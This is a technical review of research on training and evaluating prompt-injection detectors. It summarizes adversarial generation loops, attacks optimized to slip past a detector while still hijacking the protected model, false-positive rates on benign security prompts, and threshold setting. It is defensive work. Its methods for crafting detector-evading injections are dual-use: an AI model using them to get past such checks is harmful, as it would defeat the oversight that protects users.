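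## What does training against a generator that hunts for misses add?

A developer who cannot try every version of a text can approximate worst-case training with a generator that writes new attacks and keeps the ones the current detector misses.

### The closed loop

The full procedure has five steps:

1. A language model writes new attacks modelled on a few existing ones, called seeds.
2. A second check confirms that each text still works as an attack, usually by sending it to a protected model and having a judge model rate the reply.
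3. The current detector scores every working attack.
4. The missed attacks become seeds for the next round.
5. The developer retrains the detector on the missed attacks and on benign texts, then returns to step 1 with the retrained detector.

Skipping step 2 does more damage here than in ordinary augmentation. Suppose 95% of the generated texts still work as attacks, and the detector catches 95% of those and passes 70% of the texts that have become harmless. Out of 1,000 texts, it misses about 48 working attacks and correctly passes 35 harmless ones. Without step 2, the developer would label all 83 as missed attacks, and about 42% of the new "malicious" examples would be harmless.

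Step 5 matters because retraining changes the detector's weak points. Let θ₀ be the original detector, θᵣ the detector after r rounds of retraining, and M(θ) the missed attacks that the generator finds against θ. A closed loop trains θᵣ₊₁ on

M(θ₀) ∪ M(θ₁) ∪ … ∪ M(θᵣ).

If the search always targets the initial detector, the training data includes only that detector's misses, M(θ₀), however many rounds the search runs. The closed loop keeps the older sets of misses because a detector trained only on its latest misses may stop catching earlier ones. *CoER* (2026) describes a similar loop for training the protected model and also uses both current and past attackers.

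*CoDeL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) also trains the protected model in a loop. It tracks how often each kind of attack succeeds across rounds, so the search moves away from attacks that the latest model resists. The researchers wanted the attacks to change during training because fixed attack sets teach surface features. When they rewrote 48 test attacks by hand as plausible steps in the user's task, the share that succeeded against the injection detector PIGuard rose from 14.6% to 33.3%.

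### HASTE's search

In *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE*, Chen, Aranda and colleagues (2026) built a loop of this kind at the security company Palo Alto Networks. They collected about 4,500 malicious prompts, 1,000 for testing and 3,500 for generation. GPT-4o wrote each new prompt from five seed prompts. The loop used the first version of Protect AI's detector.

The researchers also tried three kinds of rewriting. Semantic rewriting paraphrases the prompt, syntactic rewriting randomly changes capitalization, spacing and punctuation, and format rewriting wraps the prompt in a structure such as JSON or Markdown. They rewrote benign prompts in the same ways.

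GPT-4o answered each prompt, and a judge model rated the reply from 1 (harmless) to 10 to check that the prompt still worked. This suits jailbreaks, but a judge of harmful replies could easily overlook an injection that makes an assistant forward an email. The paper also gives the cutoff as 2 in one place and 1 in another. In the first round, 65% of the generated prompts scored 1, either because they were harmless or because GPT-4o refused them. A cutoff of 2 would presumably remove these prompts, while a cutoff of 1 would keep them all. If the cutoff was 1, an unknown share of the supposed misses may be harmless text.

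The table compares nine ways of running the search. The middle columns show the original detector's accuracy on the generated prompts; this accuracy started at 95.91%. The last two columns show the retrained detector's accuracy on the held-out set, where the original scored 82.12%.

| Seeds taken from misses | Rewriting | Original detector, round 1 | Original detector, round 10 | Retrained after round 5 | Retrained after round 10 |
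| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 95.68% | 93.49% | 81.06% | 92.80% |
| None | Paraphrase | 67.44% | 66.16% | 93.94% | 94.14% |
| None | All three | 71.79% | 71.81% | 92.22% | 93.13% |
| 2 of 5 | None | 81.62% | 83.54% | 92.82% | 93.74% |
| 2 of 5 | Paraphrase | 57.74% | 57.18% | 93.94% | 93.84% |
| 2 of 5 | All three | 71.29% | 70.47% | 93.74% | 94.44% |
| 5 of 5 | None | 58.60% | 55.21% | 93.62% | 93.96% |
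| 5 of 5 | Paraphrase | 37.00% | 31.76% | 93.23% | 94.24% |
| 5 of 5 | All three | 60.98% | 61.35% | 92.93% | 93.03% |

Finding new misses takes far fewer prompts when the generator uses earlier misses as seeds. If the accuracy figures are shares of attacks caught, plain generation needed about 23 prompts per miss in the first round. Taking all five seeds from earlier misses cut that to 2.4, and adding paraphrasing cut it to 1.6. Paraphrasing alone, without seeds from earlier misses, needed only 3.1.

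Paraphrasing alone hid more attacks than combining all three kinds of rewriting. The detector may have treated odd capitals and punctuation as signs of an attack, which would make the combined version easier to catch.

Nearly all of the drop in accuracy came in the first round. The paper's confidence intervals for the paraphrase-only search imply about 1,200 scored prompts in round 2 and 3,000 in round 5, so each figure probably pools all rounds so far. Undoing the pooling changes little, since the strongest search would have left the detector with about 30% accuracy on the prompts from round 10 alone. The plateau more likely occurred because the target never changed. Every figure in the two middle columns comes from the original detector, so from the second round on, the generator was exploring weak points it had already found.

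It is also unclear whether these figures measure only attacks. Chen, Aranda and colleagues say that half the test data inside the loop is benign, but in their abstract they present the fall from 95.91% to 31.76% as a loss in detecting malicious prompts. If benign prompts were included, part of the fall comes from false alarms.

### What HASTE's retraining changed

All nine detectors scored between 92.80% and 94.44% on the held-out set. For a test of about 1,000 prompts, sampling error alone is about 1.5 points in either direction, so these scores give no good reason to prefer one search over another. Paraphrasing scored 94.14% without hunting for misses and 94.24% when every seed came from misses, a difference of about one prompt.

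Adding either hunting or paraphrasing to plain generation halved the number of rounds needed to reach the same accuracy. The researchers credit hunting, since plain generation needed ten rounds to reach the accuracy that the hunting searches reached in five. But paraphrasing alone reached 93.94% after five rounds, and no hunting search did better at that point.

The overall scores also don't show which prompts improved. This table shows results after round 5 for the detector trained with two of five seeds taken from misses and without rewriting. The last two columns use held-out prompts rewritten in all three ways.

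| Held-out prompts | Original | Retrained | Original, rewritten prompts | Retrained, rewritten prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benign | 70.4% | 90.3% | 27.6% | 90.3% |
| Obfuscation | 92.8% | 99.0% | 94.8% | 90.7% |
| Objective manipulation | 95.3% | 96.6% | 97.3% | 91.3% |
| Role play | 97.6% | 98.0% | 98.4% | 88.2% |
| Other attacks | 94.5% | 95.3% | 92.1% | 81.9% |

The training was designed to find missed attacks, but most of its gain on plain prompts came from blocking fewer benign ones, probably because each round also included fresh benign prompts. The category scores can only average to 82.12% if about half of the held-out set was benign. Scores on that half rose 17 to 20 points in every reported search with hunting or rewriting, which accounts for 8 to 10 of the 10 to 12 points gained overall. Detection of disguised attacks improved by 4 to 6 points, but the reported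 percentages fit a category of about 97 prompts, so the largest gain is six prompts.

The original detector blocked 72.4% of the benign rewritten prompts. Its high recall on rewritten text came partly from flagging almost anything that looked odd. Retraining raised benign accuracy by up to 62.7 points and lowered recall by up to 10.2 points, with the largest drop on role-play attacks, where the share missed rose from 1.6% to 11.8%. The retrained detector is much better overall, but it is worse on rewritten text for an operator who cares only about missed attacks.

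Some of the category figures must be wrong. On plain prompts, the paper gives identical scores in all five categories for the detector in the table above and for the one trained with the same seeds and all three rewritings. Their overall scores on the same test set should therefore match, but after round 5 they are 92.82% and 93.74%. The two detectors with all five seeds taken from misses, one without rewriting and one with all three kinds, also have identical category scores, but their overall scores are 93.62% and 92.93%.

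### The claim of durable robustness

Chen, Aranda and colleagues argue that training on attacks that had lowered the original detector's score to about 31% brought it back up to 93.96% and gave it "a more durable robustness" than training on paraphrases alone. However, these two scores come from different searches. The search with paraphrasing lowered the original detector to 31.76%, and the retrained detector scored 94.24%. The search without paraphrasing lowered the original only to 55.21%, and the retrained detector scored 93.96%.

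Even with the pairing corrected, the argument would lack support. Harder training examples might make a detector harder to fool, but testing that requires trying to fool it after retraining, and the paper reports no search against any retrained detector. The researchers scored all of them on the same prompts, set aside before the loop began, and on rewritten copies of those prompts. They suggest that their benchmark may not be sensitive enough to reveal the benefit. They could test the claim with their existing tools by running the strongest search again on the detector trained with hunting and on the one trained with paraphrases, and counting the prompts needed per miss.

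### DataSentinel's game

*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) does attack the detector again after retraining it. Unlike a classifier, its detector gives a language model, the detection model, a secret string of seven random characters and tells it to repeat the string while ignoring the text that follows. If the reply contains the string, the detector treats the text as clean. Otherwise, it flags the text as containing an instruction that overrode the order to repeat the string.

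This makes susceptibility to injection useful, so the researchers train the detection model to be easier to hijack. When they instead used a model hardened against injections, it missed 99% of the adaptive attacks in one test, and a second hardened model missed 95%.

Let g be the detection model, k the secret, and S(g, x) a loss that is small when g repeats k after reading x. Let A(x) be a loss that is small when the protected model carries out the injected task in x. For each pair of a clean text and an injected task, a simulated attacker looks for the text x that will

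maximize over x: −S(g, x) − αA(x).

The first term rewards texts that leave the secret intact and so pass as clean. The second rewards texts that still work on the protected model, so the check from step 2 is part of the objective. The defender then trains g to

minimize over g: (average of the attacker's maximum over all pairs) + β(average of S(g, x) over clean texts x).

The last term keeps the detection model repeating the secret when nobody has tampered with the text. The weights α and β, both set to 1, balance the terms.

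Solving this exactly would be very slow, because pairing each of the 500 training tasks with every other task as the injection would require 249,500 separate attack searches per round. Liu and colleagues instead pick one task at random each round as the injection and treat the other 499 as clean texts. They also search for a single short string to insert between the clean text and the injected instruction in all 499 pairs, so each round needs only one search. Three rounds, each with 10 search steps and 500 training steps, took about three hours on one graphics card, which cost $0.90 to rent.

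On 35,700 texts containing nine existing kinds of attack, the detector missed at most 7% for any combination of tasks, and it wrongly flagged one of 700 clean texts. Those attacks were not designed to evade the detector. In a more informative test, the attacker knew everything about the detector except its secret, including the model's parameters and the wording of its instruction, and could optimize each whole text for 50 steps. The averages below cover the six tests in which the application's task differed from the injected one.

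| Detection model | Missed, different tasks | Missed, same task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No extra training | 33% | 93% |
| Trained on fixed attacks | 28% | 96% |
| Trained in the game | 2% | 87% |

Comparing the last two rows gives the best evidence here that training against a generator that hunts for misses adds something that training on fixed attacks doesn't. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the detector trained on fixed attacks had 3,000 training steps and the other had 1,500, but the extra steps should have helped the fixed-attack detector, which still did worse. The attacks aimed at the game-trained detector also worked on the protected model, which scored between 0.75 and 1.00 on the injected task after reading them.

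The same-task column shows a limit of the method. If an application judges whether reviews are positive, an attacker who only wants a wrong answer can add misleading words without any instruction, so nothing hijacks the detection model.

The researchers also used the game to train a classifier in place of the secret-repeating model, and the result was weaker but more relevant to ordinary injection detectors. The classifier wrongly flagged 30% to 72% of clean texts, depending on the application's task, and missed 13% to 57% of attacks, depending on the injected task. The same kind of classifier trained without the game flagged 10% to 98% of clean texts and missed 20% to 55% of attacks. On average the game helped a little, but both classifiers were poor. One likely reason is that their clean training texts all came from a single summarization dataset, which left other kinds of clean text unfamiliar.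 The attacks in this test weren't optimized against either classifier, so the result doesn't show how well a classifier trained with the game holds up against an adaptive attacker.

The game hardens a detector only against attacks that the simulated attacker can produce. In DataSentinel's training, every attack consisted of a clean text followed by a short string and an unrelated instruction. *PIArena* (2026), an evaluation platform for injection attacks and defences, measured how often attacks on agents succeeded with different detectors in place.

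| Benchmark | No defence | DataSentinel | PIGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InjecAgent | 29% | 2% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | 42% | 32% | 15% |
| AgentDyn | 40% | 39% | 4% |
| WASP | 37% | 25% | 0% |

PIGuard, a trained classifier, let fewer attacks through on every benchmark. However, *PIArena* doesn't report how much legitimate work the agents could still do with either detector, so PIGuard may simply block more inputs overall, including legitimate ones.

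DataSentinel also missed attacks in other tests. It caught only 38.3% of queries that tried to extract an application's hidden instructions, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026). *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) reports that a new adaptive attack evaded DataSentinel. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) found that DataSentinel missed far more attacks of one new kind than the same model did without the training.

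None of the nine attacks in the original tests used encoding or translation. An instruction can hijack the detection model only if the model can interpret it, so a small model that cannot decode Base64 would probably repeat the secret and pass the text as clean. The detector would still need a decoding step in front of it.

### What it costs to attack every checkpoint

Adversarial training in the strict sense means attacking the latest checkpoint (the model's state at that point in training) at every step and training on the result. This is slow even for images, where an attacker can follow gradients to adjust each pixel by tiny amounts. Text consists of separate tokens that can't be adjusted this way, so the attacker has to try many candidates.

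Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, explain the cost in detail. They train the protected model to ignore injections, so the model under attack is far larger than a typical detector. They consider three kinds of generator:

- **A trained attacker.** A second language model learns by reinforcement to break the first, and both have to keep training together. The researchers consider this almost out of reach for anyone but the largest companies.
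- **Gradient search.** The fastest methods take about one minute of graphics-card time per example. For the 19,157 training examples, that is about 320 hours for a single pass.
- **Search by prompting.** An existing language model proposes rewordings, the model under training answers them, and a judge model scores the answers and suggests improvements.

They chose the third. Each example gets 8 candidates in each of 30 rounds, which is 240 per example and about 4.6 million across the training set. Processing examples in batches let them train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in 18 hours on 16 H200s, Nvidia chips for data centres. That is 288 hours of chip time, not counting the commercial models that wrote and judged the attacks.

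By these figures, gradient search would have cost roughly as much. A bigger drawback may be that it tends to produce unreadable strings that a simple filter can catch.

Saving the attacks from one run and training other models on them takes less compute. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way needed 7 hours on 8 chips, or 56 chip-hours. The table gives the share of test cases in which at least one of the attacker's tries succeeded. Within each pair of columns, only the training attacks differ.

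| Test attack | Llama, fixed attacks | Llama, every checkpoint attacked | Qwen, fixed attacks | Qwen, saved attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genetic search, 800 tries | 89.1% | 29.2% | 93.7% | 60.9% |
| Tree search, 800 tries | 84.6% | 31.9% | 90.1% | 46.5% |
| Trained attacker, 10 tries | 95.1% | 23.5% | 94.0% | 6.5% |

Attacking every checkpoint helped more against the two searches, while training on saved attacks helped more against the trained attacker. Because the models differ, the table doesn't show how much a developer loses by reusing old attacks, but reuse is clearly better than training on fixed templates. A change to the training loss reduced all of these rates further, to between 7.0% and 12.3% for Llama.

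The same models show that a fixed test can reveal little about this kind of training. On a fixed set of attacks, 1.8% succeeded against the Llama model trained on templates and 1.4% against the one with adversarial training and the new loss. Under genetic search, the rates were 89.1% and 12.3%. HASTE's nine detectors, which a fixed test couldn't separate, might differ just as much under genetic search, or they might be equally easy to fool.

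Attacking every checkpoint should take much less compute for an injection detector than for a large model, because a small classifier scores a text in a fraction of the time the large model takes to answer it. Most of the compute goes to writing the attacks and checking that they work, and the amount grows as the detector improves. The generator has to write about 20 working attacks to find one miss if the detector misses 5% of them, and about 200 if it misses 0.5%.

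A developer can avoid most of the checking by scoring each text with the detector first and checking only the ones it passes. In the earlier example of 1,000 generated texts, this leaves 83 to check, and the loop still finds the same missed attacks.

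## How many legitimate inputs does a hardened detector block?

Suppose an application receives a million inputs a day, of which 100 are attacks. A detector with 98% recall and a false-positive rate of 1.24% catches 98 attacks and blocks about 12,400 harmless inputs. Its precision, the share of blocked inputs that are attacks, is 98 out of about 12,500, or 0.8%. At one minute per input, a person would need more than 200 hours to check one day's blocked inputs.

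These are the error rates of a good detector. Shire and Kim's fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier had about the same rates on the ordinary test prompts in PIDS-Bench. Just over half of those prompts are attacks, so its precision there was about 99%. Precision falls to 0.8% in the example only because attacks are much rarer there.

Let π be the share of inputs that are attacks, R the recall and F the false-positive rate. Then

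precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

When attacks are rare, half of the blocked inputs are attacks only if the false-positive rate F is about πR, the share of inputs that are attacks times recall. With one attack per 10,000 inputs, F would have to be about 0.01%, less than a hundredth of 1.24%. Recall matters much less. Raising it from 98% to 100% catches two more attacks a day, while halving the false-positive rate avoids blocking 6,200 harmless inputs a day.

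Shire and Kim ran the same calculation on their own detectors. Their fine-tuned DeBERTa has a precision of 89% if one input in ten is an attack, 43% at one in a hundred and 7% at one in a thousand.

Accuracy obscures the problem even more. In LLMail-Inject, a public contest to attack an email assistant, only 0.814% of the submissions in one phase and 0.337% in the other fully succeeded. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) points out that high accuracy is easy to reach on such data. A program that always predicted failure would be right more than 99% of the time.

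### Harmless prompts that resemble attacks

The 1.24% rate applies to everyday prompts. Benign prompts that resemble attacks, such as a question about how injections work, are much harder for a detector to classify, and PIDS-Bench measures them separately.

Shire and Kim assembled 35,000 single-message English prompts and set aside 3,918 for testing. They froze the splits and published checksums so that anyone can verify that the test data haven't changed. They trained three detectors on the remaining prompts, each five times with different random seeds, and ran four existing detectors at their default settings.

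A separate set contains 1,472 look-alike benign prompts. Of these, 872 come from three public collections of chats and instructions. The researchers selected them by topic, such as security or system prompts, and not by whether a detector had flagged them. They wrote the other 600 themselves, in eight groups that include security lessons, attack analysis and fiction. Two annotators judged whether each prompt in a sample of 200 was benign, and they agreed on 199.

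| Detector | F1, ordinary test | Disguised attacks caught | Look-alikes blocked, public collections | Look-alikes blocked, researchers' own |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word counts with a linear classifier | 0.966 | 96.5% | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 0.983 | 98.8% | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.988 | 98.7% | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| Protect AI, second version | 0.904 | 90.6% | 8.3% | 41.0% |
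| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 97.0% | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0.539 | 32.3% | 10.2% | 22.3% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.569 | 48.4% | 23.7% | 9.7% |

The fine-tuned DeBERTa has the best F1 in the table and catches nearly all the disguised attacks, but it blocks almost one in three security-related prompts from the public collections. The disguised attacks were also an easy test, because the model's training data contained the same three families of disguise.

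Shire and Kim didn't train a version of the detector without those disguised examples, so the benchmark shows how a hardened detector treats benign prompts that look like attacks, but not how much the examples contributed to the blocking.

Disguise explains little of Prompt Guard 2's low recall, since the model caught 32.3% of the disguised attacks and 36.9% of the attacks in the ordinary test. If cleaning the text raised its recall on the disguised attacks to the ordinary level, it would catch about 18 more of the 405 and still miss well over half. As on the ordinary test, its narrow definition of an attack and its default threshold probably matter more. Despite its low recall, it also wrongly blocked 15% of all the look-alikes.

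The effect on an application depends on how many of its users write about such subjects. If a share s of harmless inputs is security-related, and the fine-tuned DeBERTa blocks 31.4% of those and 1.24% of the rest, its overall false-positive rate is

0.0124(1 − s) + 0.314s.

At s = 1%, this is 1.5%. At s = 4%, the security-related inputs cause half of all false alarms. These figures are only illustrative, because Shire and Kim built their set to provoke mistakes and warn against using its rates to predict those on real traffic.

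Detectors also wrongly block long documents. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) reports a test on 2,386 harmless security-related documents, including white papers and red-team reports that quote attacks. The smaller, 22-million-parameter Prompt Guard 2 blocked 21.3% of them. A simple word-based classifier blocked 51.9% at its normal threshold and 12.3% at a much stricter one. These documents mention attacks without carrying them out, and a detector that relies on an attack's wording has little basis for distinguishing the two.

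On subjects other than security, the fine-tuned DistilBERT blocked about 25% of harmless texts from the European Court of Human Rights, although that figure varied widely between training runs. It blocked 3% or less of harmless medical, financial and programming texts.

Formatting can increase false alarms. When Shire and Kim wrapped look-alike benign prompts in JSON, the fine-tuned DeBERTa blocked 72% of them. When they put a line resembling a system prompt in front, it blocked 92%. An agent that passes tool results to the detector as JSON may therefore trigger far more false alarms than plain prompts do in testing.

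### Why moving the threshold doesn't fix it

Raising a detector's threshold reduces false alarms, but Shire and Kim found no threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or above while blocking at most 10% of the look-alikes from the public collections. They tried thresholds from 0 to 1 for each of the three detectors they trained, and none met both conditions for any detector or random seed. With F1 at 0.95 or above, the lowest average share of look-alikes blocked was 22.6% for DeBERTa, 24.1% for the word-count classifier and 27.7% for DistilBERT.

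A 10% limit is generous, since few operators would accept blocking one in ten of these prompts. The Protect AI detector meets it at its default threshold, but its F1 is only 0.904. Lowering the threshold to 0.002 raised F1 to 0.929 but also raised the share of all look-alikes blocked from 21.6% to 32.2%.

Raising the threshold helps little because DeBERTa scores most look-alike benign prompts near 0 or 1. In one training run, 62.8% of these prompts scored 0.1 or less and 32.1% scored 0.9 or more, so moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 cuts the blocked share by only about 5 points. The wrongly blocked prompts score as high as real attacks, so a threshold high enough to pass them would also pass many attacks.

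Recalibrating the scores can't help either. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw outputs by a constant so that a score of 0.8 comes closer to meaning an 80% chance that the prompt is an attack. This preserves the order of the scores, so if a harmless prompt scored higher than an attack before scaling, there is still no threshold that blocks the attack and passes the prompt. In the PIDS-Bench test, temperature scaling halved the calibration error but did not change the false-positive rate.

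However, retraining can change the best threshold considerably. In five training runs of DeBERTa that differed only in the random seed, the threshold with the highest F1 on validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, although the resulting detectors performed about equally well. A developer who retrains a detector on new attacks therefore has to set the threshold again.

The word-count classifier's weights are easy to inspect and give some idea of what raises the scores. The words that count most towards "malicious" include "tool", "internal", "system", "disregard" and "instructions". About 23% of the look-alikes from the public collections contain words associated with overriding instructions. When a user asked for help writing a system prompt that would resist hijacking, the classifier scored the request 0.85.

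Sentence structure also affects which prompts a detector blocks. The fine-tuned DeBERTa blocked 59% of the public prompts that assign a role, set up a fictional scene or order something to run, and 25% of the others. Shire and Kim didn't examine the internal workings of these larger networks, so it is unknown whether the networks rely on the same words as the word-count classifier.

### Training on look-alike benign prompts

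If a detector treats security vocabulary as evidence of an attack, training it on harmless examples that use the same vocabulary should correct this. Shire and Kim wrote 419 such prompts, equal to about 1.5% of the existing training set, and retrained both neural detectors with everything else unchanged. They made sure that none of these prompts appeared in the test sets.

| Measure | DeBERTa, before | DeBERTa, after | DistilBERT, before | DistilBERT, after |
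| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F1, ordinary test | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| Look-alikes blocked, researchers' own | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| Look-alikes blocked, public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |
| All look-alikes blocked | 38.3% | 18.4% | 47.0% | 23.6% |
| F1, specialist subjects | 0.960 | 0.947 | 0.889 | 0.862 |

After hardening, false positives almost disappeared on the researchers' own prompts. On the prompts from public collections, DeBERTa's false positive rate fell by 0.4 points, or about four prompts out of 872, well within the variation between training runs. DistilBERT's rate fell by 7 points, but that drop varied too much across the five seeds to be reliable. Both detectors blocked slightly more legitimate medical, legal, financial and programming texts than before.

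The total in the fourth row is misleading on its own. The share of prompts blocked halves, but almost all of the drop comes from prompts that the researchers had written in much the same style as the new training examples.

That similarity is probably why the gain didn't transfer. From 419 extra training prompts in one style, all labelled benign, a classifier can learn to recognize the style without learning the difference between discussing an instruction and giving one. The researchers' test prompts share no text with those examples but are written in the same style, so a classifier that learned only the style can still score well on them. People who typed questions into public chatbots wrote in many other styles.

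Adding more prompts doesn't seem to help. When Shire and Kim repeated the test with 100, 200, 300 and 419 extra prompts, the share of public prompts blocked showed no downward trend. The most obvious next experiment, which they didn't try, is to use look-alikes drawn from public collections like those in the test. It would have to leave one whole collection out of training at a time, because otherwise the detector could learn the style of each source again. Block rates already differ by source. DeBERTa blocked 37% of the prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of real chatbot conversations that was absent from its benign training data, but only 5% of those from Dolly, which supplied some of its training examples in paraphrased form.

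Training on ordinary harmless data can reduce false positives on data from new sources. In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) trained one detector on application data alone and another on a mix that included harmless chat messages, then tested both on chat messages from other sources. With thresholds set to block 0.05% of harmless application data, the detector trained without chat blocked 0.32% of the chat messages, and the one trained with chat blocked 0.06%. But the detector trained with chat also caught fewer attacks, 53.7% compared with 70.9%. With thresholds set to block 1% of harmless application data, its recall was less than one percentage point lower.

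Chat messages are easier for a detector to learn than look-alikes, because most of them don't resemble an injection. Still, the result is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that false alarms fell after retraining with fresh benign prompts, and it suggests that developers should include in the training data harmless examples of every kind of text the detector will read.

### Trigger words

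A detector can also learn to treat single words as signs of an attack. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduces a test for this called NotInject. The researchers ranked words by frequency in a set of attacks and in a set of ordinary prompts, and kept those that ranked much higher among the attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise then removed irrelevant words. GPT-4o-mini used the remaining trigger words to write 339 harmless sentences, 113 each with one, two and three trigger words, and the researchers checked the sentences by hand.

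The second version of Protect AI's detector blocked 43% of these sentences. When a user asked whether it was safe to ignore a warning in some code, the detector put most of its weight on the word "ignore" and classified the question as an attack. The first Prompt Guard blocked 99%, but that figure may depend on how Li and Liu counted its labels. Jacob and colleagues found that the model's "injection" label covered harmless greetings, and its developers told them that the "jailbreak" label was closer to what most people mean by prompt injection.

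Content guards, which don't look for instructions, block far fewer legitimate inputs. In the *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) comparison, Llama Guard 3 blocked only one of the 339 sentences. Granite, another guard, blocked 1.8% of the sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three, so even these guards can react when suspicious words accumulate.

Li and Liu propose a remedy that needs no collection of look-alike prompts:

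1. Train the detector in the usual way.
2. Give it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an injection, so any token that it calls malicious reveals a bias.
3. Have a language model write 1,000 harmless sentences that contain random combinations of one, two or three of the biased tokens.
4. Add these sentences to the training data and train again from the beginning.

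They tested the remedy with and without adding 435 injections in formats that attackers use but training sets rarely contain, such as spreadsheets and log files.

| Training data | Trigger-word sentences blocked | Other harmless prompts blocked | Attacks caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public datasets | 24.8% | 21.5% | 70.2% |
| With 435 extra injections | 35.7% | 18.6% | 76.0% |
| With 1,000 harmless sentences | 10.6% | 15.3% | 71.6% |
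| With both | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

The second row is the clearest evidence here that adding only attacks to the training data makes a detector block more legitimate inputs. Recall rose by almost 6 points, but the share of trigger-word sentences blocked rose by 11. When the harmless sentences were added too, the detector kept the gain in recall and blocked about a third as many trigger-word sentences.

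The order of training matters. When the researchers continued training the existing detector on the new sentences instead of starting over, it still blocked 32% of the trigger-word sentences. A general method for discouraging shortcuts reduced that rate to 13% but lowered recall from 76.0% to 65.5%.

These gains may have the same weakness as the 419 prompts in PIDS-Bench, because Li and Liu used the same language model, and apparently the same instructions, to write both the test sentences and the new training sentences. The third column is more persuasive than the second because its prompts come from two independent benchmarks. On those prompts, the full remedy reduced the share blocked from 18.6% to 14.3%.

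A rate of 14.3% is still far too high for most applications, though benchmark prompts are probably harder than everyday traffic. When Jacob and colleagues set the finished detector's threshold to block 1% of harmless prompts in a separate test, it caught only 20.4% of the attacks.

### Setting the threshold from a false-alarm budget

Since harmless inputs vastly outnumber attacks, Jacob and colleagues recommend starting from the false-positive rate an operator can accept. The developer scores a labelled set of prompts, computes recall and the false-positive rate at many thresholds, and picks the threshold whose false-positive rate is closest to the target, rather than assuming the default of 0.5 is right.

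Their own detector, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, shows the downside of a stricter target. The last three columns apply its measured rates to the example of a million inputs a day, 100 of them attacks.

| False-positive rate | Recall | Attacks caught per day | Harmless inputs blocked per day | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 94.8% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.5% | 87.8% | 88 | 5,000 | 1.7% |
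| 0.1% | 65.3% | 65 | 1,000 | 6.1% |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | 48 | 500 | 8.7% |

Even at the strictest setting, more than nine out of ten inputs the detector blocks are harmless, and it misses over half of the attacks. A version built on DeBERTa, which is closer in size to most injection detectors, caught 43.2% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate and 31.5% at 0.1%. No usable threshold brought the false-positive rate down to 0.05%. Its ranking score across all thresholds was 0.976, which on its own would make the detector seem much better than it is.

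These recall figures are a little optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the test data. They say they should have used separate validation data. Performance at the strictest settings is also hard to measure, because if half of the roughly 24,000 test prompts were harmless, a false positive rate of 0.05% would mean blocking only six harmless prompts.

An operator can apply the method to the application's own traffic. If 1,000 false alarms are acceptable among a million inputs a day, the target rate is 0.1%, and the threshold is the score that only one harmless input in a thousand exceeds. In a sample of 10,000 inputs, only ten score above that threshold, so by chance alone the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.04% to 0.16%. A larger sample narrows the range. The operator should also read the highest-scoring inputs, because a few real attacks among them would push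 the threshold too high.

The blocking threshold needs to be chosen using scores from the complete pipeline. A threshold chosen on raw text may be wrong once a cleaning step garbles Cyrillic words, or once a decoding pass scores some harmless texts a second time, giving them another chance of being blocked.

An overall false alarm rate can hide problems for one group of users, just as it can for one language. If a company's security team sends one input in a hundred, a detector could block 10% of the team's questions and still have an overall rate of 0.1%. Shire and Kim suggest testing separate thresholds for different sources or formats, but warn that if the threshold depends on something the attacker controls, such as whether the text is wrapped in JSON, the attacker can choose the format with the most lenient threshold.

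## Does the gain survive an attack family the detector has not seen?

Most of the recall figures so far come from detectors tested on the same kinds of attack they were trained on. An attacker who finds those blocked will look for others, so a defender also needs to know how long the gain lasts. Two measurements help answer that.

One way to check is a held-out-family test. The developer trains the detector on every attack family except one, sets the threshold to block a fixed share of benign text, and measures recall on the held-out family. Comparing this recall with that of a detector also trained on the held-out family shows how much of the protection depends on having seen that family in training.

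The other is an adaptive re-test. Let S be the share of attack goals for which a fresh attacker gets a working text past the detector within b tries. Hardening has lasted if S is lower for the retrained detector than for the original. The attacker has to start again each time, because replaying attacks found against the original detector only tests whether the new one learned them. If every try succeeds independently with probability p, then

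S = 1 − (1 − p)^b,

and the attacker needs 1/p tries per success on average. With p = 1%, S is about 10% after 10 tries and 63% after 100, so a success rate means little without the number of tries.

Both measurements need to use the same false-positive rate before and after hardening. Neither test is needed for an attack family that Unicode normalization reverses exactly, but retraining a detector gives no such guarantee.

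### New wordings and related families

The mildest test uses new wording within the same attack family. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes a detector for injected instructions that take effect only under some condition. The researchers used 70% of the phrases that make up such attacks for training and 30% for testing, and repeated this with ten different splits. When the attacks were inside longer documents, the detector caught 88.0% of those built from unseen phrases, with a false-positive rate of 4.7%. Its ranking score was 0.977 on these attacks and 0.9999 on bare attack texts, but the researchers warn that a score as high as 0.9999 cannot distinguish real generalization from a shortcut.

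*BASIS* (2026) tests transfer between related families, using probes of a language model, in this test Qwen3-8B, to detect six non-adaptive types of injection. The researchers trained one probe on each type and tested it on all six. On types it had not seen, a probe's log-loss was typically 0.15 to 0.27, while a probe trained on all six types scored 0.03 to 0.04. Log-loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the probe gave to the correct label, so these figures correspond to a typical q of 76% to 86% for the single-type probes and 96% or 97% for the probe trained on all six. Probes trained on one type still worked on the others, but less well than the probe trained on all of them.

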